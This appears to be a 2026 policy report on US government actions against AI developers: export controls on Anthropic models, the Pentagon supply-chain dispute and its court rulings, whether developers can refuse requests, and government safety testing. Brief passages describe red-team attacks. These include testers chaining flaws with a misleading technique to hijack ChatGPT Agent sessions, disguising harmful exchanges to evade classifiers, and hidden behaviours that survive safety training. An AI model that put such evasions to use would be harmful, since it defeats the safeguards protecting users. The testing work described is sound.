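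The order harmed some of the people it was meant to protect. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argued that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blamed the lack of any standard process or proportionate remedy, which leaves officials with emergency export controls and private pressure. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything.

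Officials describe the results in general terms. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests. In a statement quoted by Fox Business, he based the withdrawal of the controls on the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He did not say how large those risks had been or how far they had fallen. Outsiders can check only a classifier against one technique and Anthropic's promises about early access and information-sharing. The promises may prove more valuable than the classifier, since they apply to future models. But they strengthen the government's bargaining position, whereas the legal basis for the order was the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain two particular models.

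### The administration's position in autumn 2026

President Trump's public statements changed several times over the autumn. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). On October 4 he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026).

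In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

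In November, the president accepted guardrails but opposed regulation. These positions can be reconciled if officials intervene case by case, as they did in June. The choice of Clayton also fits this approach, because an intelligence chief is well placed to bring secret evidence into decisions about a model. Using such evidence may also mean that more developers hear the government's conclusion without the evidence for it.

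A developer cannot tell from any of this what would trigger another order. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described the policy of May and June as "a blur of zigs and zags", and the president's statements since then have given companies little more to plan with. The conditions in Lutnick's letter of June 30 are still the most specific guidance Anthropic has.

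## The view that developers should refuse some government directions

In June 2026 the US government wanted two developers to be more careful with their models. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to drop limits on military use of its Claude AI models. Anthropic refused, and the administration tried to cut it off from all federal business. People can defend that refusal without objecting to government influence in general. They can hold that a developer should usually accept input that asks for more caution, but should refuse to remove a protection it considers necessary or to serve a use it considers wrong.

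### Raising a safety standard and lowering it

Under this view, government input may raise a developer's safety standard but not lower it. The standard is the level of risk the developer would accept without that input. For example, a developer that would release a model after two weeks of testing should normally agree if officials ask for four, but should refuse if they ask it to skip the tests because the army needs the model tomorrow.

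One reason to treat these requests differently is that too much caution is usually easier to correct than too little. A needless delay costs money and keeps users waiting, but a missile strike on the wrong building can't be undone. Official approval also doesn't make a model more reliable, so a model that confuses targets will still confuse them if a general requested it. Finally, a developer with customers in many countries would find it awkward to lower its standard for one government and then refuse to do so for another.

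The principle does not entitle a company to break the law. A developer under a valid order to remove a safeguard could challenge the order in court, or stop offering the model if the law allowed that.

The principle is harder to apply when two safety aims conflict. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. The court did not describe the prompts. If they concerned dangerous germs, blocking them would make it harder for someone to create a pathogen with Claude's help, but it would also withhold help from the people who would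 have to contain an outbreak.

The principle's standard concerns risk, and disease scientists at a public agency pose much less risk than anonymous users. Anthropic could therefore relax its filters for these scientists at a government's request, although a literal reading of the principle would forbid it. Developers apply the same reasoning when they give models without safeguards to CAISI for testing.

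The Pentagon could argue that soldiers are known users too. The best answer is to ask what the protection was for. A biology filter is mainly meant to stop strangers from misusing a model, so it does little good when the user is the CDC. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons rested on its belief that Claude was not reliable enough for them, and a reliability problem remains whoever the user is. Judging each protection by its purpose makes the principle workable, but leaves much to the developer's judgement.

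Extra caution can also make people less safe. When Anthropic complied under protest with the June order, companies that were using Mythos 5 to fix their own software lost access to it for at least two weeks. A developer should therefore assume that a request for caution is usually right, but tell officials when complying would put someone else at risk.

### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's demand

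American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. They always prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

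That autumn the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March.

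Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI enabled things that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The concern about reliability is largely technical and could disappear as models improve. The concern about surveillance is partly a political judgement about what the law ought to forbid, which a company has less special authority to make.

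Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. At a meeting on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its limits on use. These threats seem hard to justify together, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

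Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even for unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

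### The court rulings

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws that define a supply-chain risk differently and send challenges to different courts. Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. A federal district court in California suspended the government's measures on March 26. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it heard the case. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial management of military supplies during an active conflict (quoted in MeriTalk). In the meantime, contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

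The courts then reached opposite results.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Who can be a risk** | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| **Free speech** | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
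| **Notice** | The government had to hear Anthropic first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
| **Result** | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | Anthropic lost, 2-1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's justification rested entirely on a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government later stopped defending that claim and relied on a loss of trust instead. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

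Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao on the appeals court, saw an ordinary contract disagreement with serious security consequences. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as saying that the 2018 law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training, so in the majority's reading it could "manipulate" the product even with good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive because it appeared in a list with words such as "sabotage", and she did not think Congress had aimed the law at a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

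The rulings conflict over motive. They conflict less over the statutes than it might appear, since the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Michael's memorandum supports both accounts of the motive, because it lists Anthropic's contract terms as well as its public statements. The February 27 measures reached agencies far outside the contract, such as the federal housing finance regulator, and a wish to punish the company explains that breadth better than a dispute over a military contract term does. Anthropic's refusal alone more easily explains the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from its own supply chain.

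The appeals ruling is more worrying for other developers. Under it, a company that openly keeps a safety restriction can be labeled a supply-chain risk without evidence that it plans to deceive anyone. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different sort of threat. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians also urged the court to take the case,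 according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

The petition was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Until a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law.

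### How OpenAI and others responded

Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement. Altman said the agreement reflected prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and relied on existing law and its own technical safeguards to prevent the uses it opposed.

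In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater". OpenAI had just won the business that his company, Anthropic, had lost. OpenAI's approach could be stronger than Anthropic's in one respect. Anthropic's limits were only contract terms, and the company could not see how the military used Claude or enforce the terms technically. A model that refused forbidden tasks would still limit use if the Pentagon broke its word. But if OpenAI's contract permits every lawful use, officials have good grounds to demand a change whenever a safeguard blocks one.

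The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic by employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity. Several technology trade associations also filed in support. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, expressed concern about the September ruling in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026).

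### The case for leaving military policy to elected governments

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or rewrite surveillance law, but the public has no such control over a company's executives. Hegseth made this argument in his February 27 post, writing that the president and the American people decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". If every leading developer kept limits like Anthropic's, a handful of companies could determine what the military can do. People who approve of a company refusing to support autonomous weapons might object if it also refused to help defend an ally.

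Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) makes a more practical version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty that arises when "a mission-critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander planning an operation needs to know that the software will work and that nobody at the supplier will object halfway through.

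As evidence for this worry, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. The phone call is the stronger evidence, because a commander who needs a supplier's permission during a battle has given that supplier a veto, whereas the military can plan around a fixed limit.

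Defenders of Anthropic can reply that refusing to sell the government a product for some use is different from forbidding that use. The Pentagon found another supplier the same day. It could also build its own models or ask Congress for clearer powers. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to a competitor. This is a good reply as long as competitors exist. If one developer had a model far ahead of the others, its refusal would be much closer to a veto, and the argument for democratic control would be stronger.

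The democratic argument also has a gap, because the democratic legitimacy of "all lawful uses" depends on the law behind it, and Amodei complained that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. That is a reason for Congress to decide the matter. Until it does, neither a defence secretary nor a chief executive has a clear public mandate to decide it.

The claim that Anthropic is itself a risk depends on what a supplier can change. According to evidence before Lin that the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model already running on military systems. But the Pentagon will want newer models, and the appeals court's majority observed that the military cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". Lin had noted a month earlier, however, that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

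Testing may not catch everything. Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that a model can learn a hidden behaviour that later safety training fails to remove. But any AI supplier could exploit that weakness, and a company's open refusal of a contract term is poor evidence that it would secretly exploit it. The Pentagon would have a better reason for concern if it expected Anthropic to train future models to decline more military tasks, which the company could do without deceiving anyone. That would be a sensible reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to apply a label that also affects what other contractors may use.

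### Lawful ways to disagree, and their costs

A developer can begin by objecting privately. This is easy and leaves room for compromise, and Amodei's emails with Michael stayed courteous. But the public learns nothing about the disagreement, and officials lose little by ignoring it. The Pentagon did not change its position on either limit during three months of correspondence.

A developer can also obey an order and criticise it in public. This suits an order to be more cautious, like the one in June, because obeying does limited harm while the argument continues. It doesn't help when the developer thinks obeying is itself wrong. Public criticism can also damage trust, as when Michael cited Anthropic's press statements as a reason to distrust the company.

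Litigation can bring quick relief, as it did in California after 17 days, or none, as in Washington. It can also force the government to explain its decision. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. But Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that both cases could face years of appeals, and meanwhile customers have to guess which ruling will survive.

Declining a contract is the most direct way to keep a limit, and in this case it was the most expensive. Anthropic risked far more than its $200 million agreement, telling the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full measures would cut its revenue from military-related customers by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food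 and Drug Administration. The government pointed to Anthropic's growing revenue in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company.

Some of the cost has continued since the September ruling. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic had enough other customers to keep litigating, but a smaller developer that depended on government contracts could run out of money before a court decided its case.

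## Can a developer decline a government request?

People who want developers to decide on releases assume that developers can refuse government requests. No law obliged OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 when the government asked, and the June 2 executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. But less than two weeks before OpenAI agreed, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's newest models offline. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argued that the disclaimer means nothing if models released without clearance can suddenly face severe restrictions. Whether a request is voluntary depends on what the developer can expect if it refuses. American courts have dealt with a similar question about speech since the 1960s.

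### Persuasion and coercion in American law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from suppressing speech, but officials can try to get a private company to do it for them. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered harmful to young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it told the distributor that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions and that the local police had the lists. A police officer visited afterwards, and the distributor stopped selling the books. The commission argued that it had only given advice, but the Supreme Court held that the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats, so its compliance "was not voluntary".

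In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's insurance and banking superintendent, privately told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, so it assumed the allegations were true. All nine justices agreed that such conduct would be unconstitutional and that an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat.

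According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises Congress, several appeals courts use four factors to tell persuasion from coercion:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

In *Vullo* the justices accepted these factors as a useful guide. No single factor decides a case, and a threat can be implicit. Courts ultimately ask whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat.

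*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it can be to bring such a claim. Two states and several social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. It found that the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that government pressure caused the removals they complained about or was likely to cause more. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that lower courts still struggle to apply *Bantam Books*.

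In *Rosado v. Bondi*, the attorney general and the homeland security secretary had told Facebook to remove a group and Apple to remove an app, both of which tracked immigration agents. The judge, who granted a preliminary injunction in 2026, called the officials' statements "thinly veiled threats", according to The Indiana Lawyer. Goldman (2026), in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*, thought the case straightforward because the officials had combined their demands with promises to use their enforcement powers. He also pointed out that the government had already kept both tools out of use for many months. A developer could likewise win in court long after its planned launch date.

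### Whether releasing a model is speech

Coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a separate opinion in *Vullo* that enforcing ordinary laws often involves coercion. A developer would also have to show that officials were punishing or suppressing protected speech, and no court has settled whether releasing an AI model is protected speech.

The case for free-speech protection starts with computer code. In the 1990s the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that code can be speech. It now argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns, though it accepts that models also raise new questions. One difference is that programmers read source code to learn how a program works, while a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody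 can read that way. GPT-5.6 is even less like published source code, because OpenAI sells access to the running model and keeps the weights to itself.

A model's answers look more like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Users may have a stronger claim than the developer, because the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information. Harvard Law Review notes that a customer suing over the Fable order argued that the model and its output were "informational materials", a category that American sanctions law largely exempts.

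The settlement over Fable 5 prompted another version of the argument. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, by speechmap, objects that Anthropic and the Commerce Department privately negotiated what the model would refuse to discuss, with no published standard and no means of review. A prior restraint is a government limit on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. The objection is strongest where the new classifier blocks an explanation of a software flaw, and weaker where it stops the model from carrying out an attack, which is more action than expression.

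*The Once and Future Fable 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that courts are very unlikely to treat every use of a model as protected expression, because that would overturn much of existing constitutional law. If the First Amendment did apply, the post predicts that courts would use strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn measure. Courts might instead choose a less demanding standard. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech, but let the government regulate what the code did under such a standard.

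A further difficulty for OpenAI would have been that even a coercive request might have been constitutional, because officials gave security as their reason and nobody has suggested that they disliked any opinion GPT-5.6 might express. The four factors still help to judge how free OpenAI was to refuse.

### The four factors applied to GPT-5.6

The table separates what OpenAI or the government has stated publicly from what rests on press accounts.

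| Factor | Known | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Words and tone** | OpenAI calls it a request | Lutnick warned Altman not to launch without approval | The wording of the request and of the call |
| **Authority** | Commerce had used export controls on Anthropic on June 12 | The request came from two White House offices with no licensing powers | Whether a court would uphold such an order |
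| **Perceived threat** | OpenAI objected in public but complied | Altman told staff that complying was the fastest way to a wide release | Whether executives expected an order if they refused |
| **Adverse consequences** | Lutnick had threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties | No account describes a specific threat to OpenAI | Whether anyone mentioned Anthropic's case |

The most important disputed fact is what Lutnick told Altman. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, he called to warn Altman against releasing the model publicly without approval from government agencies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis* gave a similar account. Both relied on reporting by The Information, so they don't confirm each other. Axios, citing its own source,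 reported a milder version in which Lutnick wanted to be sure the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model. A warning would suggest coercion, while wanting the tests finished could be ordinary persuasion.

The clearest sign that the request was coercive is the authority behind it. The two White House offices that approached OpenAI mainly advise and coordinate, so a request from them alone would be fairly easy to refuse. Lutnick's involvement made refusing harder, because he had signed the order to Anthropic. OpenAI's lawyers may have doubted that export law covered remote use of a model, but Anthropic had not been able to keep its models online while that question was unresolved.

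OpenAI's public explanation is ambiguous. The company wrote that the restrictions kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders, and that it had accepted them as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This suggests that it thought refusing would prolong the delay. It might have feared an order, or simply thought that officials would be easier to work with once they had finished their tests. Cybersecurity Dive asked OpenAI why it had complied and got no reply. The Information reports that Altman gave staff much the same explanation in private, which makes it less likely that the public statement was merely diplomatic.

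Altman later called the talks "collaborative" and included Lutnick and Bessent in that description, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). This is some evidence that officials didn't threaten OpenAI, but a company that expects to need their goodwill for its next model has a reason to be polite about them. OpenAI had also considered a staged release before anyone asked for this one. A customer who sued over the delay would have had trouble under *Murthy*, because the company could say it would have delayed access anyway.

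The White House said in July that no permission was "required or granted", after OpenAI had limited the launch. A clear assurance in June that the government would not respond to a refusal with an order would have been much better evidence that OpenAI had a choice. On the public record, coercion is plausible but unproven. The request was far less explicit than the demands in *Rosado*, but it came while the government was showing through its actions against a competitor what it could do. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) noted that President Trump had not invoked the Defense Production Act, but said that AI companies "need to keep the government happy" after Fable.

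### When accepting a delay makes financial sense

A simple calculation shows how strong this pressure could be without any explicit threat. Suppose a developer cares only about money and thinks that accepting a delay will prevent an order. It should accept if

*cost of the delay < chance of an order after refusal × cost of the order*

GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. If a day of either is equally bad for the developer, accepting the government's request is the better choice only when the chance of an order is above 13/18, or about 72%.

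A day of shutdown probably costs more than a day of delay, because it interrupts customers who already depend on the model. If it costs three times as much, the threshold falls to 13/54, or about 24%. The table uses an assumed cost of $10 million per day of delay, for a total of $130 million. The cost figures are all illustrative, since neither company has published its losses.

| Cost of one shutdown day | Cost of an 18-day order | Accepting pays if the chance of an order exceeds |
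|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $180 million | 72% |
| $20 million | $360 million | 36% |
| $30 million | $540 million | 24% |
| $50 million | $900 million | 14% |

A developer might therefore accept a request it considers pointless, even if it thinks an order is unlikely. So OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence that it found the government's concerns convincing. Officials can also get developers to comply without threatening anyone, as long as developers remember one expensive order.

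The threshold also depends on when the order comes. If Commerce had restricted GPT-5.6 before its launch, no customers would have lost a service they were using, and a day under the order might have harmed the developer little more than a day of voluntary delay. The threshold would then be close to 72%. The lower figures apply to a developer that expects officials to act after the launch, as they did with Fable.

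Accepting the request may not remove the risk of an order. If a 10% chance of one remains after the developer cooperates, the 24% threshold rises to about 34%, because the delay reduces the risk by less. But the limited preview let about 20 companies use GPT-5.6, so those 13 days did less harm than a complete delay would have. If they did half as much harm, the original 24% threshold falls to 12%.

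The model leaves out several things that could change the decision. A developer can't know in advance how long an order will last, and Anthropic's letter set no end date. A competitor may launch during the delay. Agreeing once may encourage officials to ask again, while a developer that refuses may lose government contracts or early access to information about threats. The developer could also challenge an order and win, though probably not in time for the planned launch.

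The formula's most serious omission is the public, who would get most of the benefit if testing during a delay found a real danger. If testing finds nothing, hospitals and software companies will have waited for a tool that could have helped them fix flaws. A developer that follows its safety framework should ask whether the request has merit before it asks what it would lose by refusing.

### Has anyone refused without a penalty?

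There is no well-documented case of a developer plainly refusing a US government request about a release and suffering no consequences. Anthropic's conduct on June 12 is the closest thing to a test, but the two sides disagree about whether the government made a request.

POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives more detail about the calls in which officials say they urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A person close to Anthropic said there had never been any "asking", only a deadline.

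Neither the officials' account nor Anthropic's offers other developers much reassurance. If the officials are right, Anthropic declined a request and received an order within hours. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if the company had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened", implying that its response caused the order. If Anthropic's side is right, the government had already decided, and the case is weak evidence of what happens to a company that declines a real request.

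An earlier disagreement ended less badly. In April 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about security and whether Anthropic had enough computing power. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the company replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government. The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations. Anthropic could evidently dispute an objection and keep negotiating, but it is unclear whether it ever went ahead while officials still objected.

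The Pentagon's sanctions are evidence of what can happen when a developer refuses a government request. Anthropic declined a contract term and lost far more than the contract, although a California court found that part of the government's response was unlawful retaliation. But the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on a model's use, and officials who want a launch delayed might respond differently to a refusal. Both episodes also involve a company already on bad terms with the administration, and a developer with better relations might be able to refuse more safely.

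Launches by other companies don't show that a developer can decline a government request. Axios reported that Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, but there is no public evidence that officials had asked either company to wait. The administration said in June that it did not consider other companies' models to be national security threats. Developers that stay outside the voluntary framework with models too weak to qualify have not declined a request either.

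Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and an order to the developer cannot recall copies that have already spread. A government that wants to prevent the release therefore has to act beforehand. The developer may also have a better legal defence, since Harvard Law Review points out that export rules exempt software that has already circulated widely. Chinese companies have released capable open models without American permission, but most of them are beyond the reach of a US request. An American company publishing the weights of a Mythos-level model against officials' wishes would be much better evidence that developers can decline, but no such case is publicly known.

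The public record could also be misleading. A developer that quietly refuses a request has little reason to announce it, and officials who accept the refusal have little reason to publicize that other companies could refuse too. Successful refusals may therefore be more common than they appear, and so may cases in which a company gave in after a phone call. Before the June order, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that without a settled process, the government would get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

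### What record would settle the question

A useful record would cover every request, including those that developers accepted, because the government may issue an order whether or not the developer agrees. For each request, it would give the date, the public body, the exact wording, the evidence officials offered and the developer's answer. It would also list what the government did over the following six months or so, including orders, investigations and lost contracts. If officials restrict models equally often after acceptance and refusal, they are probably responding to the models. But if orders mostly follow refusals, even when the models are equally capable, developers have good reason to treat a request as a threat.

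The cost model gives a rough estimate of how many cases this would take. If each refusal had a 72% chance of leading to an order, three refusals in a row would bring no order only about 2% of the time, so seeing that happen would be good evidence that the real chance was lower. If the chance were 24%, ten refusals in a row would bring no order about 6% of the time, and eleven just under 5%. A developer that fears an expensive shutdown would therefore need to see about eleven comparable refusals without an order before it could reasonably conclude that refusing was safe enough. Real cases will differ in the model, the company and the officials involved, so the necessary number is probably higher.

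The government could provide some of this assurance sooner by promising in writing that it will not restrict a model merely because its developer declined a request, and that any order will rest on separate evidence of danger. Kessler's July testimony about the tools available to his bureau suggested instead that declining could lead to restrictions. Until officials make such a promise and keep it when a developer refuses, a company has to estimate the risk of refusing from Anthropic's experience.

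## Does government testing tell developers something they do not know?

Even a developer that is free to refuse a government request has to judge whether officials know something it doesn't. It has little reason to change a launch if government testers only repeat its own tests, but it should listen when they find flaws its staff missed, even if no law requires it to. Published results include several such flaws, mostly weaknesses in safeguards. Capability tests have more often confirmed what the developer already believed.

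### How a government test works

Testers first need access to the model, often in more than one version. CAISI and UK AISI each received two versions of GPT-5.5 before it launched in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). One was close to the product customers would get, and the other refused fewer requests.

A capability test measures how much a model could help an attacker. To test hacking skills, testers may set short puzzles that each need one skill, or build a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must break into step by step. Experts may also question the model freely. In a safeguard test, specialists try to get the protected version of the model to give forbidden answers. Testers can also watch how a model behaves on a long task when nobody is directing it.

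Public bodies can bring knowledge of real threats to the design of a test. CAISI chose the subject of DualChem, a set of 600 questions it developed with the company Scale AI about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale has kept the questions private so developers can't train models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 leading models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. A developer that tested only openly malicious requests could easily miss this.

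Testers often have little time. The GPT-5.5 system card gives no dates for the government tests, but SecureBio, a non-profit that tested the model's biology skills, worked from April 2 to April 9, two weeks before the launch. It tested versions that differed slightly from the final product. The June 2026 executive order allows government agencies up to 30 days.

The developer normally sees the results and publishes a summary in its system card. UK AISI also publishes some findings. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when a developer may see a classified assessment.

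### Flaws that testers found in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the two institutes in posts published in September 2025. CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and acts in a user's accounts. Its staff got past other protections, which had at first seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker, by combining the flaws with a technique for misleading the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The product was already public, so the finding did not affect its launch date.

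UK AISI had been testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse since May 2025, with access to internal information about how those protections worked. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and the company responded to some by changing its software, its enforcement rules or the training of its classifiers.

Government teams tested Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One attack disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic wrote that it restructured its safeguards against the whole class of attack because blocking this one example would not have been enough. It also thought repeated access had helped, since testers who knew the system well could find more complicated weaknesses than newcomers.

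Both companies admitted to flaws that their own staff had missed and had little to gain by inventing them, although they did have reason to present these partnerships favourably.

### GPT-5.5: a familiar capability and an unknown jailbreak

The government tests of GPT-5.5 show how measuring a model's abilities differs from attacking its safeguards. CAISI found the model did better than earlier GPT models on hacking puzzles and on a test of finding software flaws, but its experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they questioned the model themselves. In biology, CAISI worked with other US agencies on scenarios relevant to national security and found no broad increase in ability over a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse.

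UK AISI published more precise results for hacking:

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks, at least one success in five attempts | 71.4% ± 19.8 | 90.5% ± 12.9 |
| Expert tasks, single attempt | 52.4% ± 19.2 | 66.7% ± 15.9 |
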